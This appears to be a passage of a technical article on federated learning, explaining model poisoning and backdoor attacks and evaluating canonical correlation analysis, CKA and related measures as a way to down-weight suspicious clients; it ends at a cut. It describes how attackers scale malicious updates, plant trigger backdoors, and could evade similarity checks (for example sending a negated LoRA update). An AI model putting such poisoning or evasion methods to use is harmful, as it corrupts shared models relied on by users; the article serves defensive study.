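# Weighting federated learning clients by canonical correlation analysis to limit poisoning

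## Federated learning, poisoned clients and unequal data

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the copies into a shared global model. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and WeBank uses it for credit ratings of small firms, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences.

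The server never sees the clients' data. This protects their privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking how a client produced its contribution. A malicious client can train on doctored examples, or skip the training and send arbitrary numbers. One defence compares the internal activations of the clients' models, for instance by canonical correlation analysis (CCA, a statistical method for finding what two sets of variables have in common), and gives less weight to clients whose models look unusual. How well this can work depends a good deal on how much honest clients differ from one another, and they can differ a lot.

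### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). Training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current global model $w_t$, which is just a long vector of parameters.
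2. Each client starts from $w_t$ and makes a few passes over its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, and repeats.
3. Client $k$ sends its trained model $w_{t+1}^k$ back.
4. The server takes a weighted average, which becomes the global model for the next round:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

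Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the client's aggregation weight. A client with 300 of the round's 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.3, and the weights sum to 1. (Since the data never leaves the client, a server running plain FedAvg has only the client's word for $n_k$.)

Most work on attacks uses an equivalent form based on client updates. A client's update is its trained model minus the global model it received, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Because the weights $n_k/n$ sum to 1, averaging the models is the same as adding the weighted average of the updates to the old global model: $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,\Delta_k$.

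McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks produces a good network. They trained two digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, since every client begins the round from the same $w_t$.

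### How far one client can move the mean

Suppose ten clients have equally large datasets. For one parameter, the nine honest clients send the updates 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The tenth client can bring the overall mean to −5 by sending −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5, or to −500 by sending −5,009. Nothing in the formula prevents this, and the same attack works on every parameter at once.

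Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that a single client can make any fixed weighted sum of updates with non-zero weights equal any vector it chooses. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction.) To hit its target exactly, the client must know the other clients' updates, and the paper assumes it does. Without that knowledge, it can still push the mean as far as it likes.

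The proof holds for any fixed weights, so reducing a suspected client's weight only means that the attacker has to send a larger number. If the server cuts the tenth client's weight from 0.1 to 0.01, leaving 0.11 for each of the others, the client has to send −599 instead of −59 to drag the mean to −5. To protect the mean, the server has to either cap the size of updates or make a client's weight shrink at least as fast as its update grows.

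### Two kinds of damage and how to measure them

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting the training. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, a malicious client alters its training examples but may then train exactly as instructed. In model poisoning, it tampers with the training procedure or the finished update.

Attacks also differ by aim. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the global model worse overall. A crude attacker sends random noise, or computes an honest update and flips its sign. An attacker can also flip labels, so that with ten digit classes every 0 becomes a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on. One subtler attack, A Little Is Enough, computes the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates at each parameter, then shifts its own values by a small multiple of that deviation so that no single value looks odd. The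 damage from untargeted poisoning is measured as the drop in test accuracy, the share of ordinary held-out inputs that the global model classifies correctly.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger of the attacker's choice. To plant one, the attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger (a small patch of pixels, say), changes the copies' labels to a target label and trains on the copies along with the original images. The resulting model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. Test accuracy does not reveal the backdoor because the test images carry no trigger, so the second measure is the attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model assigns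 to the target label.

When one of ten clients is malicious, averaging its update with nine honest ones weakens the backdoor. Attackers usually compensate by scaling up the malicious update. In the model replacement attack, the malicious client multiplies its update by roughly the number of participants (divided by the server's learning rate, if that isn't 1), which cancels the division in the mean. With ten clients, the update is sent at about ten times its original size, so averaging returns it to full size. The −59 example used the same method, but here the target is a working backdoored model.

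Neither measure means much alone. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that always outputs zero is immune to attack but useless. Similarly, a model so damaged that it never outputs the target label has an attack success rate of zero. Tests of backdoor defences therefore need both measures, preferably alongside the accuracy that the same system reaches with no attacker and no defence.

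### Unequal data and the parameter alpha

Client data is IID ("independent and identically distributed") if the training examples are assigned to clients at random. Each client then holds a small random sample of the whole, so its average error matches the global one in expectation. McMahan and colleagues call every other case non-IID and treat it as normal in federated learning, since the data on a phone reflects one user's habits.

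*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) separates three ways in which clients' data can differ. Under label skew, clients hold different mixes of classes, as when one hospital specialises in a few diseases. Under feature skew, the same class looks different from client to client, for example because people's handwriting differs. Under quantity skew, some clients have more data than others. In tests on nine datasets, label skew reduced accuracy the most, especially when each client held only one class. Feature skew and quantity skew had little effect on FedAvg.

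Experimenters usually have to split one ordinary dataset among simulated clients. A common method for creating label skew comes from Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, and gave 500 training images to each of 100 clients. For each client they drew ten class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that sum to 1. Its concentration parameter, alpha, sets the skew. Each client's images approach an even mix of classes as alpha grows without limit, and a single randomly chosen class as alpha approaches 0.

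For intermediate values of alpha, one can calculate how uneven a client's data will be. At alpha 10, a client's 500 images divide on average into about 146, 96, 71, 55, 42, 32, 24, 17, 11 and 5, from its most common class to its least common. At this setting, a client usually has images from all ten classes. At alpha 0.1, roughly three clients in four have more than 95% of their images from a single class. Two images picked at random from the same client belong to the same class 18% of the time at alpha 10 and 92% at alpha 0.1, compared with 10% for a perfectly even mix.

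Papers define alpha differently. Hsu and colleagues divide alpha equally among the ten classes, so each class gets a parameter of alpha/10. Li and colleagues draw how each class is split among the clients, and they use the full value, which they call beta, for every client. With ten clients, a value of 10 in their method gives an almost even split, and 0.1 gives a noticeably milder skew than in Hsu and colleagues' method. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) criticises this lack of consensus. When a defence is reported to work at alpha 0.5, the skew it was tested on depends on which definition was used.

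Skewed data lowers accuracy even when every client is honest. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients and no attacker. FedAvg reached 66.12% accuracy when the clients' data distributions were nearly identical (alpha 1000) and 43.22% under extreme skew (alpha 0.03). Accuracy was still 63.41% at a moderate level of skew, so most of the loss occurred beyond that level. A defence that reports a final accuracy of 45% on very skewed data may therefore have stopped an attack completely or done nothing, depending on the accuracy the same clients reach without an attack.

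### Robust averages and the honest outlier

The classical defence against poisoning is to replace the mean with an aggregation rule that is robust to outliers. Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ closest other updates, where $n$ is the number of clients and at most $f$ are malicious. It then keeps only the update with the lowest score. Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that work one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients, while the trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

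Despite the −59, Krum and the median both return 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end returns 0.975.

Suppose an honest client takes the attacker's place, and it is the only one with pictures of some rare class. If its update at this parameter is 6, the correct mean is 1.5, but Krum and the median still return 1.0, and the trimmed mean returns 1.025. The client has almost no influence, and since its data will be just as unusual in the next round, the model may never learn the rare class. The rules are working as designed. The guarantees of Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest updates come from one distribution, and those of Yin and colleagues assume that all honest machines sample their data from one distribution. An update far from the others is good evidence of trouble under these assumptions, but when clients' data differ, it may just come from an unusual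 client.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give a starker example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, where slightly more than half of the clients hold the value −1 and the rest hold +1. The true mean is about 0, but Krum and the median must each return −1 or +1, so they ignore nearly half the clients. They also measured the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and in the non-IID runs the clients held different digits.

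| Rule | Test accuracy, IID clients | Test accuracy, non-IID clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Centered clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

With no attackers, aggregating updates by their median lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, models trained with the robust rules that lost accuracy had learned only the two or three most common digits. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such rules, still warn that robust methods can discard honest updates as outliers when data is highly non-IID. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that defences that act during training often fail to stop poisoning on such data, because malicious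 and honest updates become hard to tell apart.

One fix, from Karimireddy and colleagues, is to put the updates into small random groups, average within each group, and pass the group averages to Krum or the median. These averages resemble one another more than the raw updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard honest clients' contributions as outliers. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group, so with groups of two, the share of bad inputs can double.

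The last row of the table points to a different fix, centered clipping. It starts from a guess at the mean and moves any update further than a set limit from the guess back to that limit. In the running example, with a guess of 1.0 and a limit of 1, the attacker's −59 counts as 0 and the mean is 0.9. When the outlier is instead the honest 6, it counts as 2 and the mean is 1.1. This is below the correct 1.5, but the rare client still affects the mean, and will do so again in the next round.

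Like clipping, the defence by representation similarity keeps every client in the average but gives suspicious ones less weight. Clipping uses the distance between parameter vectors, whereas CCA and related methods measure how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs. The server then converts that similarity score into an aggregation weight. The hope is that an honest client with unusual data will look less suspicious by this measure than by distance, and that a malicious client will not.

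## How canonical correlation analysis compares two networks

To compare two networks, a server first feeds both the same fixed set of $n$ inputs, called the probe set, and records the activations of one layer in each. The first network's activations form a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. The second network's activations form a matrix $Y$ whose rows correspond to the same inputs. Each matrix is called the layer's representation.

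The neurons of a layer have no natural order, so two networks can learn the same features but represent them in different neurons, or spread one feature over several. Subtracting $Y$ from $X$ would therefore compare the networks poorly. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by treating each neuron as a vector of its $n$ responses to the probe set, and the layer as the subspace these vectors span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Two layers are then alike if their subspaces lie close together, even if their individual neurons differ. CCA, which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, measures how close the subspaces are.

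### Canonical correlations and principal angles

CCA finds one weighted sum of $X$'s neurons and one weighted sum of $Y$'s neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the probe set. That correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. The second is the best one available to a new pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) write it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

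$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\, w_Y^i} \operatorname{corr}(X w_X^i,\; Y w_Y^i) \quad \text{with } X w_X^i \perp X w_X^j \text{ and } Y w_Y^i \perp Y w_Y^j \text{ for all } j < i$$

If the layers have $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons, there are $p = \min(p_1, p_2)$ of these correlations. Computing them takes four steps and no trial and error:

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that every neuron's responses average zero.
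2. Find an orthonormal basis for the column space of each matrix, meaning a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace as the neurons. Call these $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$.
3. Multiply them to get $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, which holds the dot products between the two sets of basis vectors.
4. Take the singular values of that product. These are $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots \ge \rho_p$, all between 0 and 1.

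This works because the correlation between two centred vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. Any weighted sum of $X$'s neurons equals $Q_X a$ for some vector $a$, and the sum has the same length as $a$. The same holds for $Y$'s neurons and $Q_Y b$. When $a$ and $b$ have length 1, the correlation between the two sums is therefore $a^\top Q_X^\top Q_Y b$, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$.

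The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair. For example, two planes through the same point in ordinary space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0, with cosine 1. The second is the angle at which the planes meet. (The same angles can also compare two clients' datasets directly, with no network involved.)

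A server needs one number per client, so it has to average. Both of these averages are in use:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i \qquad\qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\,\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X \rVert_F^2$$

The squared norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Below, "mean CCA" means $\bar\rho$ and "mean squared CCA" means $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$. The two can differ widely. For example, if every correlation is 0.5, mean CCA is 0.5 and mean squared CCA is 0.25.

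### A reference and two clients

A small example has four inputs and two neurons per network. Take three response patterns over the four inputs: $x_1 = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, $x_2 = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ and $z = (1, -1, -1, 1)$. Each averages zero, each has length 2, and all three are perpendicular to one another. The reference network's neurons are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Client A's neurons are $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. Client B's are $x_1$ and $0.6x_2 + 0.8z$. The two activations for each input are then:

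| Input | Reference | Client A | Client B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1.4) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, −1.4) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1, −0.2) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) | (−1, 0.2) |

Client A's numbers differ from the reference's, but its neurons span the same plane. Subtracting half of its first neuron from its second gives exactly $x_2$. Both canonical correlations are 1, so mean CCA is also 1.

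Client B shares $x_1$ with the reference, but its second neuron is mostly $z$, a pattern that the reference network doesn't have. Dividing the columns by their length of 2 gives the orthonormal bases, and their product is

$$Q_X^\top Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6, so mean CCA is 0.8. Mean squared CCA is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68.

### Why a perfect score allows a different geometry

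Client A gets a perfect score because CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map. Multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix leaves the subspace spanned by its columns unchanged, so the canonical correlations don't change either. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) groups similarity measures by which changes to a representation don't affect the score. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect nearly all measures, and rotations and uniform rescaling don't affect many of them. CCA is unaffected by all of these changes, and also by stretching some directions while shrinking others.

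Raghu and colleagues regard this tolerance as an advantage, since the next layer can undo any such map. Replacing the activations $X$ by $XA$ and the next layer's weights $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product $XW$ unchanged, so the network's output stays the same.

Kornblith and colleagues accept this but doubt that it makes the two representations equivalent. Gradient descent converges first along the directions with the most variance, so stretching a layer changes what the network will learn next. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. An index that ignores scale gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their highest-variance directions or only in their lowest-variance ones.

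In federated averaging, the server averages each layer separately, so it could average client A's stretched layer with another client's unstretched one, and neither client's next layer would fit the result. A CCA score of 1 means that two layers carry the same information in linear form, but their parameters may still be unsafe to average.

### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a measure that takes scale into account, centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts from pairs of inputs instead of neurons. For every pair, take the dot product of their activations in the first network, which is large and positive if the network treats the two inputs alike. Do the same in the second network. CKA is high if the two resulting tables of similarities, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, agree. With centred columns, its linear version simplifies to

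$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Another similarity function, or kernel, can replace the dot product, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results in most of their experiments and used the dot product, which gives the linear version, by default.

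In the example, inputs 1 and 2 are unrelated in the reference network, since the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0, as are inputs 1 and 3. In client A, inputs 1 and 2 have a dot product of 4, so they look alike, while inputs 1 and 3 have a dot product of −4, so they look opposed. Client A's CKA with the reference is therefore 96/(5.66 × 21.17), or about 0.80, compared with 1 for CCA. Client B's CKA is 21.76/32 = 0.68.

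The two measures are closely related. Let $u_X^i$ be the principal directions of $X$ (the perpendicular patterns over the inputs along which its activations vary, strongest first), and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the amount of variation along each. Define the same for $Y$. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2 \qquad\quad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

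Both formulas add up the same overlaps between directions. CCA counts every overlap equally, whereas CKA weights each one by how much the two networks vary along the directions involved. The reference network's variation is split evenly between two directions, while client A's is split about 87 to 13, which lowers its CKA to 0.80. Client B's variation is split evenly, like the reference's, so its CKA equals its mean squared CCA.

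### SVCCA and PWCCA

Counting every direction equally is a problem in real networks because many directions contain little except noise. Raghu and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that restricting a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions their method ranked highest left the network nearly as accurate as with all 512. Plain CCA would give the other 487 directions about 95% of the weight. It also has to rescale every direction to the same length before comparing, which amplifies the weakest directions and any noise in them.

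SVCCA, for "singular vector CCA", drops the faint directions first. It applies a singular value decomposition to each representation, keeps the strongest directions until they explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on what is left. If $m_X$ and $m_Y$ directions survive, the score is

$$\bar{\rho}_{\text{SVCCA}} = \frac{1}{\min(m_X, m_Y)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

Raghu and colleagues motivate the first step, the decomposition, with an example in which plain CCA cannot distinguish two layers. Layer P has 50 dimensions. Layers Q and R each have 200, of which 50 match P. The other 150 are noise in Q but carry other useful information in R. Comparing P with either layer gives the same 50 correlations of 1. The decomposition distinguishes Q from R because it reduces Q to about 50 directions but does not reduce R in this way. However, the averaged score is still the same for both, because the formula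 divides by the smaller dimension count, which is 50 each time. A server that uses only the average therefore cannot tell Q from R.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) replaced the cut-off by a weighted mean in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a network in training and its final version keep changing long after its accuracy has settled. The directions that settled early stayed put, while the late ones kept drifting, which suggests that they were noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) weights each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for:

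$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i} \qquad\quad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert \langle h_i, x_j \rangle \rvert$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction in $X$, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the response vector of neuron $j$. Morcos and colleagues tested the measures on artificial pairs of 200-neuron layers with responses to 2,000 inputs. The layers in each pair shared between 20 and 199 dimensions, and weaker, independent noise filled the rest. As the number of shared dimensions fell, the plain mean dropped steeply, PWCCA changed little, and SVCCA was in between.

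The weights come from only one of the two networks, so the score depends on which one the server picks. This choice can matter for a third client, C, whose neurons are $x_1$ and $0.01z$. Client C has lost the reference's second feature, and the output of its own second neuron is almost zero.

| Measure | Client A | Client B | Client C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean CCA | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
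| PWCCA, weights from the client | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| PWCCA, weights from the reference | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

SVCCA discards the silent neuron and averages over the one that remains, which matches the reference perfectly. Client C therefore ties for first place, even though it lacks half of what the reference network has. PWCCA ranks client C near the top when it uses the client's weights, but last when it uses the reference's. A defence that converts such scores into aggregation weights would treat client C as its best or worst client depending on which method and which network's weights it uses, and a paper may mention that choice only in passing.

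The name alone doesn't show which version of CCA a paper used. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), for instance, reduces both representations to their ten strongest directions and calls the result simply CCA.

### Why the probe set must be large

Client C's mean CCA of 0.50 is the lowest that any two-neuron client could have received in this example. Centring four responses leaves them in a three-dimensional space, where two planes through the origin always share a line. The first canonical correlation is therefore 1 for any client whose two neurons span a plane, even if they output random numbers.

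Larger probe sets weaken the effect without removing it. After centring, the responses of each neuron lie in a space of $n - 1$ dimensions. Suppose the two representations are independent, with $p$ neurons each, so that one subspace points in a random direction relative to the other. A random vector of length 1 in $n - 1$ dimensions has, on average, a fraction $p/(n-1)$ of its squared length inside any fixed subspace of $p$ dimensions. Mean squared CCA is the average of exactly these fractions over the basis vectors, so

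$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^2_{\text{CCA}}\right] \approx \frac{p}{n-1}$$

The table below gives the expected scores for two unrelated layers of 64 neurons. The CKA column assumes that every neuron outputs noise of the same strength, which makes linear CKA about $p/(n+p)$.

| Inputs in the probe set | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA | Linear CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
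| 1,280 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 12,800 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

With 128 inputs, a network that has nothing in common with the reference still gets a mean CCA of 0.64. At 65 inputs or fewer, both subspaces fill the whole space, so every correlation is 1 and the score contains no information. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every index that is invariant to invertible linear maps, including CCA, has this problem. Such an index gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs, because some invertible map turns each of these representations into any other.

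CKA is still usable when neurons outnumber inputs because it isn't invariant to all invertible linear maps, but the table shows that a small probe set inflates its scores too.

The server needs about twenty inputs per neuron to bring the mean squared CCA of unrelated layers down to 0.05. For Raghu and colleagues' layer of 512 neurons, that is more than 10,000 inputs, roughly the whole CIFAR-10 test set. If the server first reduces each layer's representation to ten directions, it needs only 128 inputs to bring the expected score for unrelated layers down to 10/127, or about 0.08. However, changes a client makes outside those ten directions then no longer affect its score.

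### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues devised a check for whether a similarity measure gives sensible answers on trained networks. It uses two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting parameters. For each layer in one network, they use the measure to find the most similar layer in the other. If the measure is good, this should be the corresponding layer, so that layer 3 matches layer 3.

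They ran this on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the output layer, and on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. (A Transformer is the architecture behind current language models.) Activations can be read at four points in each Transformer sublayer, so the last column gives a range.

| Measure | Layers matched, convolutional networks | Layers matched, Transformers |
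| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

The convolutional networks have nine layers to choose from, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Most of the CCA measures did no better than that, and mean CCA did much worse, so it systematically favoured wrong layers. Changing SVCCA's variance cut-off didn't help. Linear CKA was almost always right.

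All the measures worked on the Transformers, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. This complicates the case for preferring CKA, which people often base on the convolutional result. The Transformer layers were all equally wide, and the probe set had 75,804 words and word fragments. CCA probably benefits from both the equal widths and the large probe set, though the experiment did not vary them separately.

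*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* repeated the check in 2022 with five larger convolutional networks (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10. It reports that CKA again matched every layer correctly, as did a variant that corrects for similarity among the inputs.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked for a measure that ignores differences that don't matter, such as the random seed, and reacts to differences that do. They began with pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. By CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 or 10 of its own.

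For the second property, they deleted the principal directions of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with those that had the least variance, and tracked how well a simple classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from what remained. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and chance was 50%. They counted the deletions as detectable once the score changed more than it would with a different random seed.

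| Measure | Directions deleted before the damage is detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA gives most of its weight to the few strongest directions. This makes it stable across seeds, which helps it in the layer-matching test, but it also means a network can lose nearly all the others before the score changes much. The Procrustes distance in the table rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Ding and colleagues found it the most consistent of the measures across their tests. Two networks with a high CKA can still behave differently on altered inputs, as Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* with a pair that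 scored 0.967.

These results apply only partly to federated learning. The seed tests compare networks that started from different random parameters, which adds noise in the faint directions and makes the CCA scores unreliable. Clients in a round of federated averaging all start from the same global model, so their neurons begin in the same order with the same faint directions, and brief local training may not change them much. CCA could therefore work better between clients than between seeds, and its greater sensitivity in the deletion test would then be useful. This is a guess, because neither test used networks that started from the same parameters.

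In an experiment closer to poisoning, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. In the early layers, PWCCA found all the networks about equally similar. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to one another than those trained on shuffled labels were. The networks trained on shuffled labels were as far from one another as from the correctly trained ones, even though they had all learned the same wrong labels. Cosine and Euclidean distance between the activations did not reveal the difference. The result is encouraging for detecting corrupted labels on a server, but shuffling every label is far cruder than what a careful attacker would do.

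Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) include versions of this test in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures. They randomise none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the labels. The benchmark has six tests because, in their view, there is no general ground truth for how similar two networks are. Networks can differ in accuracy, individual predictions, the features they rely on or their training data, and a measure may track one of these differences and miss another.

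Some of the differences that CCA distance picks up will be harmless. Morcos and colleagues also compared 200 networks trained on identical, correctly labelled data with various learning rates (the size of each training step). By CCA distance, the networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to learning rate, although many reached similar test accuracy. An honest client that trains with an unusual learning rate could therefore look like an outlier.

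## What the server compares, and what it must be allowed to see

To score a client by CCA, a server needs two matrices to compare. The designer must choose what the matrices contain, which layer they come from and which model serves as the reference. Several published federated systems have made these choices in using CCA or its principal angles to study training or to group clients with similar data. None of these systems is a defence against poisoning, but their results show how the measures behave among honest clients.

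### Activations on a probe set

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Federated Learning*, wanted to know which layers turn out alike across clients, so that devices with little memory could skip training those layers. They let 128 clients train for 1,000 steps without any averaging and compared the resulting models in pairs. Their main test used ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with strong label skew (alpha 0.1). For each pair of models and each layer, the procedure was:

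1. Feed both models the same validation images, which no client had trained on, and record the layer's activations.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix and keep the top four singular vectors.
3. Run CCA on the two sets of four vectors and average the four correlations.
4. Repeat on several small batches and average the scores, since decomposing one large matrix takes too much memory.

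This is SVCCA with a fixed number of directions instead of a variance cut-off. Lee and colleagues stopped at four because adding more hardly changed the result and took much longer to process. Keeping so few also limits how much small batches inflate the correlations.

They report the highest score among all 8,128 pairs of the 128 clients, which describes only the two most similar clients. Designing a defence requires knowing how low an honest client can score.

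To compare activations, the server must be able to run each client's model and must have suitable inputs. The inputs don't need labels, which makes them easier to collect than a test set, but their content affects the result. In *Inner Product-based Neural Network Similarity*, Chen, Miao and Qiu compared networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Their CCA score, the square root of mean squared CCA, was above 0.8 when the probe images also came from CIFAR-100. It fell to 0.59 with images from other datasets, such as house numbers and celebrity faces. CKA was similarly inconsistent.

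If unfamiliar images lowered every client's score by the same amount, only a server with a fixed cut-off would have a problem. It would be worse if they also narrowed the gap between honest and malicious clients' scores. Chen and colleagues tested no malicious clients, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Weights instead of activations

Chen and colleagues avoid probe data by comparing part of the weights. In their networks, each convolutional filter is a weighted sum of a few small building blocks called filter atoms, typically nine grids of 3 × 3 numbers. All clients share the coefficients in these sums and train only their own atoms. Each atom therefore plays the same role in every client, so the server can take the cosine similarity between two clients' atoms, layer by layer.

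Across 45 pairs of networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100, this score had a correlation of 0.93 with CCA. Chen and colleagues also used it in federated learning, where each client combined its model's predictions with those of the most similar clients. Accuracy under FedAvg rose from 83.78% to 85.82% when similar clients were selected using the atoms, and to 85.65% when they were selected using CCA.

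The method works only if every client trains in this format with the same coefficients. A malicious client that changed its coefficients could alter its model's behaviour while its atoms, and hence its score, stayed the same. A server using the method as a defence would have to accept only atoms.

*HiLoRA* (2026) uses principal angles to compare clients' weights directly. Its clients fine-tune a model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$. The server smooths each client's $B$ over rounds, measures the principal angles between the column spaces of the smoothed matrices, and groups clients with small angles between them.

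A defence based on this comparison would miss an obvious attack. $B$ and $-B$ span the same subspace, so a client could send $-BA$ instead of $BA$, reversing everything it had learned, and the angle between the honest and reversed updates' subspaces would still be zero.

### Subspaces of the clients' data

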